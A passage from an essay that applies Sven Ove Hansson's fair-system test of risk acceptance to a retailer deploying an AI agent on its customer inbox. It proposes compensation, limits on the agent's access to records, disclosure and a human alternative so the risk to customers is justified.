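The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. I may put you at risk by driving to work, for instance, because you may do the same to me and we both gain from the roads. Hansson rejects giving each person a veto over risks imposed on them, because almost everything people do puts someone else at slight risk. He also rejects simply adding up harms and benefits, because that lets one person's gain excuse another's harm.

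This test doesn't produce a number, and people will disagree about what is fair, but it does distinguish the two agents. The furniture maker mostly risks its own money for its own benefit. The retailer exposes customers to a risk they don't impose on it in return, so it has to give them enough of the benefit to justify the risk.

The retailer can do this without asking 10,000 people for permission. Pell can count customers' losses in the register as if they were the company's own, promise to compensate anyone harmed, and block the agent's access to records it doesn't need. She can also tell customers that an agent reads the inbox and offer another address where a person answers, at no extra charge and with no longer wait. If the agent no longer saves money after these steps, the savings came at the customers' expense.
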